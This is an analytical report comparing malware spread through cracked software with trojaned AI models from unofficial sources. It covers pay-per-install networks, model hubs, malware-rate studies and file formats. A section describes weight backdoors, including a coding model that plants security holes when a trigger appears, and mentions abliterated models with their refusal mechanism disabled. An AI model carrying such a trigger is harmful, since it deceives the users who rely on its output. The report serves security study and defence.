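# Malware in cracked software as a precedent for trojaned AI models from unofficial sources

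## Cracks, keygens and unofficial models: the background

Cracked software is commercial software that runs without a valid licence. A crack is a modified program, or a patch for one, that removes the licence check, and a keygen is a program that generates working licence keys. People get both from warez sites, which offer or link to unauthorised copies of software, and from peer-to-peer (P2P) networks, where users download files from one another rather than from a central store. For decades these channels have also carried trojans, files that do, or seem to do, what the user wanted while installing something else. A keygen makes a convenient trojan because the user has to run it, expects antivirus software to flag it, and has no vendor to ask whether the copy is genuine.

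People now share artificial intelligence models in ways comparable to the sharing of cracked software. A developer who releases a model openly publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. The weights are saved in a checkpoint, a file or set of files that anyone can download, alter and pass on. Much of this sharing happens on hubs, sites where anyone can publish and download models. Hugging Face is the largest, and ModelScope is a Chinese counterpart. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, counted more than 3 million models and 18 million users on Hugging Face when Nvidia, the chipmaker he runs, agreed to buy it.

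On the face of it, downloading a model from a stranger on such a site is like downloading a crack from a warez site. How similar they really are depends on who handles each kind of file between its maker and its user, and on what those people stand to gain.

### How a crack reaches its user

Many cracks start in the Warez Scene, a closed international network of groups that race one another to release pirated software, games, films and music. According to *Warez* (Eve, 2021), suppliers obtain the original, crackers remove the copy protection, and couriers rush the result between private servers known as topsites. Members compete for prestige, which brings access to more topsites, and care little about money. *Vanity, cracks and malware* (Kammerstetter, Platzer and Wondracek, 2012) examines cracks from the downloader's side. According to a summary in UC San Diego's *Malware in File Sharing*,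 it found that the groups want reputation, while the public gets cracks and keygens through third-party hosts that carry advertising.

Reputation gives a Scene group a reason to keep its releases clean. A release carries a text file that credits the group and a checksum file that shows whether anyone has changed the contents. Topsite software checks the files during the upload, and rival groups flag releases that break the rules. Eve's documents date mostly from around 2000 and record how members describe themselves, so they are better evidence of the Scene's norms than of its conduct. Still, the cracks generally work. An analysis in Help Net Security's *Top cracking software methods and piracy groups* traced 59 per cent of the sampled releases to five groups out of 212, and found a valid way around the licence check in every one.

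These safeguards apply only within the Scene. Members leak releases to public P2P networks and file hosts, and others copy them to warez sites. Somebody may combine the program and the crack into one installer, shrink it, rename it or translate it. By then the downloader has no contact with the group that made the crack and seldom has a trustworthy copy of the checksum to compare. Eve allows that financial gain may motivate the lower-level public sites, even though it does not motivate the Scene.

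Malware can enter at any of these handovers. The cracker could put it in, though that would risk the group's reputation. A repackager can add it to the installer, an uploader can swap the file, and the owner of a warez site can change what the download button delivers. Criminals can also pass off malware as a known group's crack without that group's involvement. ThaiCERT's *Malware (Infostealer) Spread Through Pirated Game Installations* (2025), drawing on research by the security company Bitdefender, reports that in late 2025 criminals presented malware as pirated copies of the game Battlefield 6 from two known cracking groups, RUNE and InsaneRamZes.

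*Fake pirated software sites serve up malware droppers as a service*, a 2021 report from another security company, Sophos, traced such a chain from search engine to infection. Researchers searched for the names of well-known products followed by the word "crack" and kept finding 15 sites in the first two pages of results. The download buttons sent visitors through tracking servers, which checked their browser and operating system, and then to a password-protected archive. In one campaign, the archive held an installer but no cracked program. The installer displayed an error so that the user would think the program had failed to install, while the malware fetched its next stage. The same button could deliver different malware from one week to the next, because the network's operators sold downloads to whoever paid.

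This trade is called pay-per-install because distributors earn a fee for each computer on which they install someone else's program. Sophos found that a few hundred dollars in cryptocurrency bought hundreds or thousands of downloads, and that one network promised site owners up to $5 for each install. A single infection may serve several customers at once. Unit 42's *Untracked Nightmares* (September 2026) documented an operation in which one loader (a program that only fetches other programs) delivered three unrelated malware families to the same machine, each with its own controllers. The person who builds the bait page therefore needs no malware of their own and may not know what they are spreading. CloudSEK's *The Anatomy of an Attack* (2025) reported that one Pakistan-based network had 1.88 million installs and $4.67 million in revenue, or about $2.50 an install. The network mainly distributed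 infostealers, malware that copies passwords, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets and sends them to its operator.

### How an open model travels

An open model usually starts as a publisher's release, meaning that the organisation or person that made it uploaded it to their own page. Others then adapt it in several ways, often one after another.

Large models do not fit on ordinary computers, so a common early step is conversion. Volunteers and companies quantize the model, storing each weight less precisely to shrink the file, and save the result in a format that a particular program can load. GGUF, a format common on personal computers, holds the weights, the settings and a chat template in a single file. The template is a short script that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. Two other formats matter for security. Pickle, a Python format long standard for weights,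 can run code when a user opens the file, while safetensors was designed to hold only data.

Other people change how the model behaves. A fine-tune is an existing model that has been trained further. An adapter is a small add-on file of weights that changes a base model's behaviour. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that most generative models on Hugging Face now rely on adapters. Some fine-tunes and edited copies are made to remove refusals, and users call these uncensored models. Some of them are "abliterated", which means that someone has disabled the small part of the model's internal machinery that governs whether it refuses. People may then repost any of these files under a different account, or keep a copy, called a mirror, on another site in case the first one disappears.

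Intermediaries who repackage other people's models now account for a large share of model downloads. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed Hugging Face's download logs from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day. Four of the nine authors work for Hugging Face, which gave the study access to internal data. In the last year of the logs, three organisations that mainly repackage models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for over 22 per cent of downloads of recent models. lmstudio-community alone had 16.4 per cent, followed by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose own releases had 9.6 per cent. One of the ten most downloaded models was a copy of Wan 2.1, a video generator, repackaged for a popular image and video program.

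The two supply chains differ most in why people use unofficial sources. Software vendors don't supply cracks for their own products, so everyone who wants one has to deal with strangers. People who want an open model can nearly always get it from its maker, and most who go elsewhere do so for practical reasons, because the original is too big or in the wrong format for their software. Licences commonly permit the copying, and the repackager often works openly under a stable name. Users of converted models have done nothing that would stop them from reporting a bad file, but they also have less reason to be suspicious than someone looking for a keygen.

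The model chain can also be longer and harder to trace. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and drew up family trees, some of them sprawling, that link fine-tunes to their parents. They relied on metadata and model cards, the pages on which uploaders describe their models, so they could see only what uploaders had declared. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* found that over half of the hub's models had no model card and fewer than 30 per cent named a parent. A user who picks a model with no named parent cannot tell from its page what it descends from or how many people have altered it.

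### What "unofficial" can mean

Much advice about models warns against "unofficial sources", a phrase that covers situations with quite different risks. The safest option is the publisher's own page on a hub, which still requires the user to trust the publisher, the security of the publisher's account and the hub. Few people would call this page unofficial, but users find it on the same site, through the same search, as everything else.

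A third-party upload is a copy, conversion or fine-tune of a model that someone other than the original developer has put on a hub or elsewhere. On Hugging Face, the clearest sign is the account name at the start of the model's address. A fine-tune counts even though its uploader did real work on it, because the user depends on that person as well as on the original developer. The category ranges from uploads by lmstudio-community, which has a huge following, to those from newly opened accounts.

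Hugging Face hosts what its users upload, whereas a vendor's shop sells only what its owner has chosen to stock. By early 2025 users were adding more than 100,000 models a month, and Huang has promised that the site will stay open to every model builder. Its content policy bans models designed to generate malicious code or gain unauthorised access, and in early October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, that its uploader had labelled as abliterated for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the same uploader's other unrestricted models stayed up. Such takedowns happen after publication and reveal little about the files that remain. Without the name of the account, knowing that a model came from Hugging Face is therefore about as useful to a security team as knowing that it came from a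 file host.

Channels outside any hub include torrents, mirrors, file hosts, links in chat groups, and websites that offer an installer for a model or for the program that runs it. A torrent is a small file that specifies what P2P software should fetch and how to check it. In a comment thread on Hugging Face, users worried about the hub's future have discussed moving models to a P2P registry, and one of them was already building it. The tool behind hf-torrent's *HuggingFace Models, Via BitTorrent* turns any model in a user's download folder into a torrent. Its demonstration lists a 13.5-gigabyte copy of Llama 2, from a family that Meta releases only to people who accept its conditions.

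A torrent is not unsafe in itself, because the software checks every piece against fingerprints that the torrent's creator supplied, so the strangers who pass the pieces along cannot alter them unnoticed. The user must still trust the creator, who may have altered the model before making the torrent. *Llama Garden introduces BitTorrent and web seeds for decentralized LLM distribution*, a short news summary, describes a service that addresses this by tying each torrent to a specific version on Hugging Face. If that link is reliable, the user gets the same file that Hugging Face hosts, with only the risks of downloading it there. An installer from an unknown website has no similar safeguard and is much closer to the bait pages that Sophos followed.

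### Code payloads and weight backdoors

"Trojaned model" also has two meanings, and the crack precedent applies more closely to one than to the other. One meaning is a code payload, ordinary malicious software that comes with a model and runs on the user's computer. It might run when a program opens a pickle file, when the user starts a script from the model's page, or as an extra step in an installer. The model itself may work perfectly or may not exist. Either way, the malware can read files, steal passwords and install further programs, just as it could if it came in a keygen, and the pay-per-install trade could distribute malware this way without changing how it operates.

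A weight backdoor is a hidden behaviour trained into a model's weights that appears only on a trigger, such as a phrase in the prompt. For instance, a coding model could write sound programs until the prompt mentions a certain company, and then leave a security hole in its answer. The backdoor is stored as numbers rather than code, so a data-only format such as safetensors offers no protection, and antivirus software has no malicious program to recognise. But the backdoor can act only through what the model produces. In a chat window on a laptop, it can mislead the reader but cannot open a cryptocurrency wallet. It can do more harm if the model has permission to run commands or send messages.

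Pirated software has no close equivalent to a backdoor in a model's weights. The nearest would be an accounting program that a cracker had altered to occasionally get a sum wrong. Pay-per-install customers, who pay to have programs installed, have no obvious use for that. Evidence from cracks is therefore mainly evidence about code payloads, and applying it to weight backdoors requires a further argument about who would want one and why.

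### Six expectations

If the precedent is a good guide, the following should hold for models too. Cracked software itself fits some of these expectations only loosely.

1. Infection is commoner in redistributed copies than in publishers' releases. Every handover gives another person a chance to add something, and the original maker has a name to lose. The test has to compare rates. Third parties probably upload far more models than original developers do, so they would supply most of the malicious files even if every upload carried the same risk. The rate per download matters as well, since a handful of established repackagers serve so many users. An equal or higher rate among publishers' own releases would count against the expectation, and so would a run of hijacked publisher accounts.

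2. Redistributors add the payload, not the original author. For cracks, the author is the group that defeated the licence check, and the suspects are those who repackage its work or borrow its name. The counterpart for models is whoever made the thing the user came for, whether that is a base model or a popular fine-tune. Makers who put malware into their own working models would count against this. A person who trojans his own fine-tune would thus fit the first expectation, because the file is a third-party upload, and contradict the second.

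3. The lure is something paid for, withheld or forbidden. Among models, that would mean supposed copies of paid services, leaked or restricted weights, and uncensored models. The last group is large: Stokel-Walker reported more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". That number shows how much bait of this type would blend in, but not whether any of it is infected. Even for ordinary software the rule has exceptions. Victims of the operation that Unit 42 traced had searched for cracked programs and game cheats, but also for a Bluetooth driver and for WinDirStat, a free tool that shows what is filling a disk. If malicious uploads mostly imitate free models that anyone can get from their makers, the expectation fails.

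4. A few actors supply most of the malicious files. Behind the many warez sites there are often shared services. The network that CloudSEK exposed had 5,239 affiliates and 3,883 sites, according to ITPro's *Warning issued as new Pakistan-based malware group hits millions globally*. Intrinsec's *Pakistani freelancers building cracking websites for stealer-delivery* (2025) linked more than 300 cracking sites to a single set of name servers, the machines that direct visitors to a web address, and Unit 42 attributed over 10,000 distinct loader files to one group. These figures establish that big suppliers exist. They do not give any supplier's share of the whole, and thousands of affiliates are "a few actors" only if one counts the service and not its resellers. For models, many unrelated uploaders with one or two malicious files each, and no common code or servers, would count against the expectation.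 Anyone who counts should first set aside security researchers, who sometimes upload harmless demonstrations in batches.

5. The payload is ordinary crimeware for theft or mining. Infostealers dominate the recent reports. AhnLab's *December 2025 Infostealer Trend Report* names ACRStealer, LummaC2 and Stealc as the most widespread among those disguised as cracks and keygens, and the company was still tracking this disguise every month in AhnLab's *May 2026 Infostealer Trend Report* (2026). Gen Digital's *Crackonosh* describes malware from cracked programs that disables antivirus software and uses the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency. Ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, stretches the description. Sophos found two families of it on the bait sites, and Yu (2024), in *CrackedCantil*, showed how it can arrive in the same bundle as infostealers and run last, after the others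 have had time to work. It is still crime for quick money against whoever turns up. Espionage against chosen organisations would be a different matter, as would sabotage, or a weight backdoor with a real victim, and a pattern of such cases among models would count against the expectation.

6. Scanners catch known malware and miss new malware, while false alarms teach users to ignore warnings. Sellers of malware change their files often and keep them out of scanners' reach. AhnLab counts separately the samples that it collected before VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus engines, had any information on them. Password-protected archives, which scanners cannot open during the download, turned up in Sophos' investigation and again in SANS Internet Storm Center's *Lumma Stealer infection with Sectop RAT (ArechClient2)*, where an analyst had simply searched for cracked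 software and followed a result. Unit 42 found a gate that sent automated scanners to a decoy page. The false alarms have a different cause. A harmless crack tampers with another program's code and may disguise its own to keep rival groups from copying it, both of which look like the work of malware, so a user who has seen several harmless cracks set off an alarm has little reason to heed the next one. Scanners that reliably caught new malicious models on first appearance would count against this expectation, and so would a low rate of false alarms. The claim about users is harder to test, because a download count does not show who saw a warning and went ahead anyway.

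## Measurements of malware in pirated software

Testing whether malware is more common in redistributed copies than in original releases requires a malware rate for pirated software. Published rates range from under 2 per cent to well over 100 per cent. Some of this variation is real, because malware was much more common on some file-sharing networks than on others. The rest arises because research teams counted different things as malware and divided their counts by different totals. Both choices also matter for model hubs, where a rate per file and a rate per download can differ just as widely.

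### Four infection rates from one set of scans

Kalafut, Acharya and Gupta (2006), in *A Study of Malware in Peer-to-Peer Networks*, modified the client programs of two P2P networks, Limewire and OpenFT, to record other users' searches and the responses, each of which was one computer's offer of one file. If the file was a program, a compressed archive or a Microsoft Office document, their software tried to download it and scan it with the open-source antivirus program ClamAV. It skipped music and video, which seldom carry malware. The team started in April 2006 and collected data for 45 days on Limewire and 37 days on OpenFT.

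The software usually downloaded a file only once, even if many computers offered it, and applied the scan result to every response with the same file name and size. The infection rate calculated from these scans therefore depends on the denominator used.

| Malicious items as a share of | Limewire | OpenFT |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct files that the team downloaded | 35.5% (27,717 of 78,004) | 3.4% (599 of 17,758) |
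| Responses offering those files | 68.4% (928,644 of 1,357,229) | 3.2% (6,718 of 211,604) |
| All responses offering programs, archives or Office files | 37.6% (928,644 of 2,468,327) | 1.8% (6,718 of 381,851) |
| All responses, music and video included | 2.8% (928,644 of 32,788,921) | 0.02% (6,718 of 30,538,152) |

Counting distinct files gives a file with one host the same weight as a file with a thousand. Counting responses comes closer to what a user saw in the search results. On Limewire this nearly doubles the rate, because an average of 22.9 addresses served each infected file and 6.2 served each clean one. On OpenFT the clean files had more hosts, so the rate falls slightly. The 37.6 per cent is a minimum, because files that the team failed to download are counted as clean. The last row is not in the paper but can be calculated from its totals. It is the relevant row for somebody who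 was looking for songs and never opened a program.

None of these rates measures what people downloaded, because the researchers ruled out observing downloads for privacy reasons. Downloads may differ from these rates, since a user who wants a film may well ignore a small program file with the film's name.

Two pieces of malware account for almost the whole Limewire result. A trojan that ClamAV labels VB-100 produced 83 per cent of the malicious responses, a worm called Alcan.D brought the total to 98.5 per cent, and the third most common type brought it to about 99. Without the top two, the paper's counts put malware at only about 3.2 per cent of the remaining downloadable responses, the same as on OpenFT. The 68 per cent figure therefore mostly reflects two widespread infestations and is a poor measure of how often people tampered with software. Malware on OpenFT was also concentrated,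 with a single address at a New York cable provider serving 67 per cent of the malicious responses, all of them copies of one worm.

The malware counts by search term give some support to the idea that cracks are especially dangerous. On OpenFT, "crack" returned more malware than any other search, with 872 malicious responses, followed by "adobe" with 422. On Limewire, however, film titles led the list, and "scary movie 4" returned 19,003 malicious responses. Kalafut and colleagues do not report how many clean responses each search returned, so a term could rank first just because many people searched for it.

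### Worms, torrents and computers from the shop

*Malware Prevalence in the KaZaA File-Sharing Network* (Shin, Jung and Balakrishnan, 2006) reported similar results for KaZaA, a more popular network at the time, using a different method. A crawler searched the network for 24 terms over three days in February 2006 and three in May. It compared the fingerprint KaZaA supplied for each file on offer with those of 364 known malicious files, without downloading any files. The crawler found matches in 22.9 per cent of responses in February and 15.2 per cent in May. The share of computers offering infected files barely changed, from 12.6 to 13.0 per cent, so anyone who had only the first measure would have thought the problem had shrunk by a third. Both measures miss any malware that was not already on the list.

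The search terms came from the most popular titles on download.com, a site for freeware and shareware. For two chat programs, ICQ and Trillian, more than 70 per cent of the responses in May were malicious. People could get both programs from an ordinary download site, which suggests that the lure need not be something paid for, withheld or forbidden. The malware also posed as commercial products, such as a full version of Photoshop.

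The malware also spread in a way that has little to do with cracking. After infecting a computer, it copied itself under many attractive names into the folder the user shared with the network. Shin and colleagues found that the types with the most names and the most variants had infected the most machines. Most of the distributors were therefore victims who did not know what they were sharing. A model normally reaches a hub only when someone opens an account and publishes it, so the percentages from KaZaA and Limewire are a poor basis for predicting what hubs contain.

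BitTorrent is a closer match, because a person has to create a torrent and list it on an index site. Berns and Jung (2008), in *Searching for Malware in BitTorrent*, picked new torrents by hand from four such sites over nine days and scanned the downloads with ClamAV. Of the 379 downloads, 70 (18.5 per cent) contained malware. Fifteen of these posed as keygens or activation tools, six as file-sharing programs and five as tools for copying discs.

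The sample was limited to torrents in an "application" category that were no larger than ten megabytes and had appeared within the past day. The size limit excludes most complete commercial programs but leaves many keygens and small utilities. The age limit means the sample could include bad torrents that nobody had yet had time to complain about. Users do seem to have noticed the malware, since they stayed connected to infected torrents for an average of 5 hours 25 minutes, against 9 hours 25 minutes for clean ones, although the clean group had only 14 torrents. Berns and Jung considered telling users to avoid unpopular torrents, but then found the popularity count easy to fake.

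All three projects scanned whatever matched a search or a category, whereas Kammerstetter and colleagues concentrated on cracks and their makers. *Malware in Pirated Software*, a 2016 study from the National University of Singapore by Kumar, Madhavan and colleagues, cites that work for the view that bundling with pirated software is a common way for malware to reach a computer. For the study, contractors posing as ordinary customers bought 194 new desktops and laptops from shops in 11 countries in late 2013 and early 2014. They did not ask for pirated software, but sellers often included it to close the sale. The researchers copied each hard disk and scanned the copies with five antivirus programs.

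Kumar and colleagues found malware on 63 per cent of the computers. The national figures range from 31 per cent in the United States to 100 per cent in Mexico, but no country contributed more than 20 computers and Mexico contributed 11. A larger weakness is that the study had no comparison group of computers with licensed software from similar shops, so it cannot separate the effect of the pirated programs from that of a careless or dishonest seller. Another is that 55 of the 177 strains of malware were "hacktools". Kumar and colleagues took these as a sign of organised criminals collecting passwords, but antivirus companies use the same label for activators, which make an unlicensed copy of Windows or Office run and may do nothing else. A computer would have counted as infected even if the scanners found only an activator.

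*Unveiling the Connection Between Malware and Pirated Software in Southeast Asian Countries* (Iqbal, Aman and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger follow-up led by the same university. The researchers scanned about 750 pirated programs from 165 DVDs, 300 P2P downloads and the hard disks of 90 new computers, using seven antivirus engines. The reported "infection rates" were 117 per cent for the DVDs, 26 per cent for the downloads and 96 per cent for the hard disks.

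A rate above 100 per cent is possible because the rates count detections per hundred programs, averaged over the engines. A DVD with five kinds of malware adds as much as five DVDs with one kind each, so you cannot calculate the share of clean programs from them. Iqbal and colleagues are wrong to treat 96 per cent as the chance of getting malware with a new computer. Their figures work out at about two and a half detections per machine, which could mean a few on every computer or dozens on a small number of computers.

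The low figure for downloads is the most interesting result about online sources, and the hardest to interpret. Iqbal and colleagues suggest that the sites had tried to keep malware out. But the contractors bought the computers and discs in 2015 and 2016, whereas the team downloaded its files in 2022, so the difference may be due to the year rather than the source. The team also chose downloads that many people were sharing, so there had been time for someone to notice any malware in them. The researchers scanned the installers without running them, so they would have missed anything that an installer fetches later, as the droppers on the bait sites do.

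They also cite earlier research on free programs from public download sites that found malware in 30 per cent of samples. The two studies used different counting methods, so comparing their results doesn't show that pirated programs are safer. But a rate for pirated software means little without a rate for ordinary software from comparable places, which none of these file and shop studies collected.

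### Following people instead of files

Telang's *Does Online Piracy make Computers Insecure?* avoided some of these problems by observing people's own computers. It used a Carnegie Mellon University panel of people recruited in Pittsburgh who had agreed to run monitoring software on their Windows machines. The analysis covers 253 users during 2016 and records how long each user spent on various kinds of website each month and how many new malware files appeared on their computer.

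The 174 people who visited infringing sites had an average of 1.5 malware files over the study, compared with 1.4 for the 79 who never did, though the gap was wider excluding adware. This simple comparison is unhelpful because the first group also spent about 31 hours a month online, compared with about nine for the second, and people who spend more time online have more chances to pick up malware.

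Telang therefore estimated a within-user model, which compares each person with the same person in other months. In simplified form:

malware in month *t* for user *i* = α(*i*) + δ(*t*) + β₁ log(total time) + β₂ log(time on infringing sites) + other controls + error

The term α(*i*) is a separate constant for each user that absorbs everything about that person that stays the same through the year, measured or not, such as caution, technical skill or a taste for risk. The term δ(*t*) does the same for each month, so an outbreak that hits everyone does not distort the result. β₂ then measures whether users pick up more malware than usual in months when they spend more time than usual on infringing sites. The other controls include time on gambling, gaming and adult sites.

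Telang found that malware counts rose with time spent on piracy sites. The estimate of β₂ was 0.054, with a standard error of 0.027. Telang reads this as 0.05 extra malware files a month for a doubling of time, which is about 20 per cent of the monthly average of 0.24. This is slightly too high, because doubling a quantity raises its natural logarithm by 0.69, not by 1. The printed coefficients give increases of roughly 14 to 16 per cent across his main models. The effect is modest either way. With the corrected figures, a user with the average malware rate would take more than two years of doubled time to pick up one extra malware file.

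The statistical evidence is also weaker than the summary suggests. When adware is excluded, the within-user estimate is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. A second model, designed for counts with many zeros, gives much stronger evidence, but it treats differences between users as random instead of giving each user a constant, so it controls less fully for unmeasured differences.

A within-user model also cannot account for factors that change from month to month. For example, someone might try dubious free programs in the same months that they visit pirate sites, and the malware could come from the programs. Telang acknowledges that he would have liked a method that accounted for such influences. He measured how long users spent on a site but not what they did there, so he could not trace a malware file to a particular download.

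For the crack precedent, the most important detail of this study is its definition of "infringing". Telang built his list of infringing sites from Google's record of copyright complaints and from lists of notorious sites by the US Trade Representative and the film industry's trade association. These sources cover film, television and music as well as software. Time spent watching a pirated television series therefore counts the same as time spent looking for keygens, although only the search for keygens normally ends with the user running a stranger's program. The effect for warez sites alone could be considerably larger than 20 per cent, but we cannot tell from this study.

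### Who pays for infected cracks

Nobody had to pay to spread the worms of 2006, but pay-per-install services charge customers to distribute malware, at prices that depend on the victim. One service that Sophos examined let customers pay a deposit in Bitcoin, fill in a web form and choose which countries to target. It charged more for the United States, Canada and Australia. Visitors on phones, Macs or Linux machines were no use for the main campaign, but they still brought in money when they were sent to fake virus alerts, dating sites or pages promoting browser extensions.

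The Sophos researchers found 286 archives on a badly configured server. The archives were named after different cracked products, but all contained the same dropper, a program that installs other malware, with varying settings and payloads. An archive's product name is therefore very little help in identifying where the malware came from, and counting infected "products" would greatly overstate the number of suppliers. The malware was often disguised as cracked security software, and 15 of the downloads the researchers examined were labelled as unlocked copies of Sophos' own HitmanPro. Sophos reported one of the main redirecting servers and Cloudflare blocked it, but two days later some of the bait sites were working again through a new server.

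The buyers include infostealer operators. Trend Micro's *Websites Hosting Cracks Spread Malware, Adware* (2021) traced the infostealer CopperStealer and an advertising program called LNKR to crack sites supplied by pay-per-install networks. The trade also serves customers who don't steal in the usual sense. *Fake-download campaign uses trojanized installers to deliver monetization payloads* (Xu, 2026) described an operation that Microsoft was tracking in November 2026, in which a single installer delivers several paid "offers".

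According to IntelFusions' *Fake cracked-software installers rent out victims' PCs* (2026), a summary of Microsoft's findings, the lures included cracked audio plugins, games, activators and driver tools. One bundled offer routed strangers' internet traffic through the victim's computer, another enrolled the machine in a distributed-computing platform, and a third installed unwanted utilities. The installer reported on each offer separately, with codes for the affiliate and the placement, so the operators could see which offers had worked. If security software blocked one, the installer continued with the rest. Some of the products have legitimate uses, but the bundle is malicious because it installs them silently.

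Such a bundle only loosely fits the expectation of ordinary crimeware, since it makes money from bandwidth and computing time. It also shows a risk in counting operations from company reports, because two warnings from two large companies may well concern the same supplier. Microsoft's antivirus labels the files OfferLoader, and Antipov (2026), in *Вредоносное ПО начали продавать как рекламу* ("Malware is now sold like advertising"), uses the same label for his account of the network of 10,000 loaders that Unit 42 had traced two months earlier.

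Infostealers are now mostly rented. The developer of Lumma, one of the most widespread, maintained the program and its servers, while paying affiliates ran their own campaigns and collected the stolen data through a control panel. Its users included ransomware groups. Besides the usual passwords, cookies and cryptocurrency wallets, Lumma took documents and data from email and VPN programs, according to Microsoft's *Lumma Stealer* (2025). A session cookie can be more useful to a thief than a password because it gives access to an account that is already logged in.

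In May 2025, Microsoft, the US Department of Justice and police agencies in Europe and Japan acted against Lumma. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* reports that the company seized or blocked about 2,300 web domains under a court order, and that the Department of Justice took over the central command system. In the two months before the action, Microsoft had identified more than 394,000 infected Windows computers. That figure can indicate scale, but it is not a count of people who ran cracks, because Microsoft names cracked programs on file-sharing platforms as only one of six infection routes. The others are phishing emails, false advertisements, hacked websites, fake verification pages and delivery by other malware.

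The action did not permanently remove Lumma from cracks. In December 2025, AhnLab still listed it among the three most common infostealers disguised as cracks and keygens. ReversingLabs' *Infostealers highlight malware-as-a-service trend* has since described a newer program, RemusStealer, as a possible variant of Lumma.

ACRStealer, also on AhnLab's list, shows how much a vendor's account of infection routes depends on where the vendor looks. ESET's *Amatera*, from October 2026, concludes that the infostealer Amatera is very probably ACRStealer renamed. It was available for $199 a month by the end of 2024, and in the first half of 2026 it was the infostealer ESET detected most in Latin America. ESET says it spreads through hacked websites, search advertisements, targeted emails, fake documents and fake verification pages, and does not mention cracks. AhnLab collects malware disguised as cracks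 and finds many samples of ACRStealer among it. Both accounts can be right, because each affiliate chooses how to spread the malware.

The recent reports thus show that criminals successfully distribute infostealers through cracks, but not what share of infostealer infections begins with a crack. For the comparison with AI models, that share matters less than the fact that distributors do not care which product they use as bait. An affiliate who is paid per install can put up a page for a pirated game one week and a page for an AI product the next. Criminals have already put up pages for AI products.

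### Why clean cracks set off warnings

Every malware rate based on antivirus scans includes some files that do no harm beyond breaking a licence. Clean cracks trigger scanners because they tamper with other programs and often disguise their own code. reverse.put.as' *Cracking the crackers* (2025) explains that groups hide their methods from rivals because developers often keep the same protection from one version to the next, so a rival who can read one crack can release the next one first. The writer, an experienced analyst of such code, could not tell at first glance whether one protected crack was hiding malware or only its cracking method.

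Antivirus companies flag some programs as a matter of policy, including AutoKMS, a common activator for Windows and Office, which they label a hacktool. Iqbal and colleagues consider it harmless from a trusted source, but add that a copy from an untrustworthy one may contain other malware. The same alert can therefore be a false alarm or a correct warning, and the user has no way to tell which.

Malware counts can vary widely with the choice of antivirus engine and the number of engines that must agree. In the Singapore-led follow-up, the most sensitive engine reported 132 detections per hundred programs and the least sensitive 30. On the hard disks, one engine found about half as much adware as another but three times as many trojans, so the engines differed in more than strictness. Telang counted a file as malware only if at least 30 per cent of the engines on VirusTotal flagged it. Without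 that threshold, his average would have risen from about 1.5 files per user to nearly 18, so fewer than 30 per cent of the engines had flagged most of the suspicious files. Some of these files were surely false alarms, and others may have been new malware that most engines could not yet detect.

Scanners also miss malware. Kalafut and colleagues waited a week, downloaded 30 distinct Limewire files that had seemed clean, and found three types of malware that they had not detected before. Scanners also miss malware inside password-protected archives and malware that installers download later. Kumar and colleagues call their figure of 63 per cent a lower bound because no scanner catches everything. That would be true if every detection were genuine, but their count includes activators, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

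Users therefore learn less from a warning than they should. Limewire's filter for hiding suspicious search results caught about 6 per cent of the malicious responses, with a false-positive rate of nearly 17 per cent, so users had good reason to distrust it. People who expect antivirus warnings from cracks may also fail to notice when the warnings stop. Gen Digital discovered the Crackonosh malware after customers reported that their Avast antivirus had disappeared. People who visit pirate sites show no sign of compensating with better protection. In Telang's panel, they were no more likely than others to have antivirus software installed.

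### Who paid for the research

Software makers, film studios and security companies benefit if the public believes piracy is dangerous. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group of software makers, has pointed out that countries with more software piracy also have more malware. Poorer countries tend to have more piracy, but they also tend to have older computers, fewer updates and less money for security, so the correlation is weak evidence that piracy causes malware infections.

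Digital Citizens Alliance's *Digital Bait* (2015) is a more serious study with a campaigning purpose. The group commissioned the security company RiskIQ to scan 800 sites that offered pirated films and television, and 250 other sites for comparison, over four weeks. RiskIQ found malware at least once on 33 per cent of the piracy sites and 2 per cent of the others. The rates per visit were 8 per cent and 0.3 per cent, and the report's headline claim that users of piracy sites are 28 times more likely to get malware is based on these.

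The study was cautious in that RiskIQ counted only confirmed cases and the group offered its data to anyone who wanted to repeat the work. Other choices made the contrast between piracy sites and legal sites starker. The comparison group included 100 legal media sites from a directory that promotes alternatives to piracy, and a site counted towards the 33 per cent after a single incident in a month. Twenty of the piracy sites exposed more than three-quarters of their visitors, which raised the average per visit.

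The researchers downloaded no files, and they left out sites for pirated games because game files are mostly programs and so carry a more obvious risk. Digital Citizens Alliance measured malware delivered by web pages, and 45 per cent of that malware needed no action by the visitor. The result concerns the danger of visiting a film site and has no direct bearing on what is inside a crack. Iqbal and colleagues mention a study that found malware in over 97 per cent of the high-risk advertisements on film piracy sites, but the figure does not cover other advertisements.

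Security companies have a different bias. They publish what they detect among their own customers or in the channels they monitor, and they sell protection against the malware they report. Their accounts of how an operation works are still the best available, because they usually include file fingerprints and web addresses that competitors can check. Sophos's reconstruction of the bait sites therefore deserves more confidence than any company's claim about how common such infections are.

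Independently funded studies do not reliably report lower rates. The highest rate per response, 68.4 per cent, comes from a university team. It is also not always clear whether research is independent. Neither of the Singapore-led papers names a funder, although the research included the purchase of 284 computers. Telang thanks the US National Security Agency and a research initiative on digital entertainment. His estimate and the 28-fold headline figure can both be correct, because his concerns changes in one person's habits and the other concerns the risk of a simulated visit. Of the two, only his is based on malware measured on real people's computers, and it supports a much milder warning.

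## Technical analysis: how a downloaded model can run code

A keygen is a program that its user runs on purpose. Someone who downloads a model normally loads it with other software, such as Hugging Face's Transformers library or the desktop application LM Studio. Whether a stranger's model can take over the computer therefore depends on what that software does with each of the model's files.

### From download to first reply

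A model on a hub is usually a folder containing the weights, a configuration file that lists the model's dimensions and other settings, and often a chat template. Some folders also contain Python code. Downloading these files should not run any code. With the Transformers library, the user then loads the model with a single line of code. Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains that the library creates a model with random weights, using the dimensions in the configuration, and then replaces those weights with the ones from the checkpoint. The chat template is used later, when the user enters a message.

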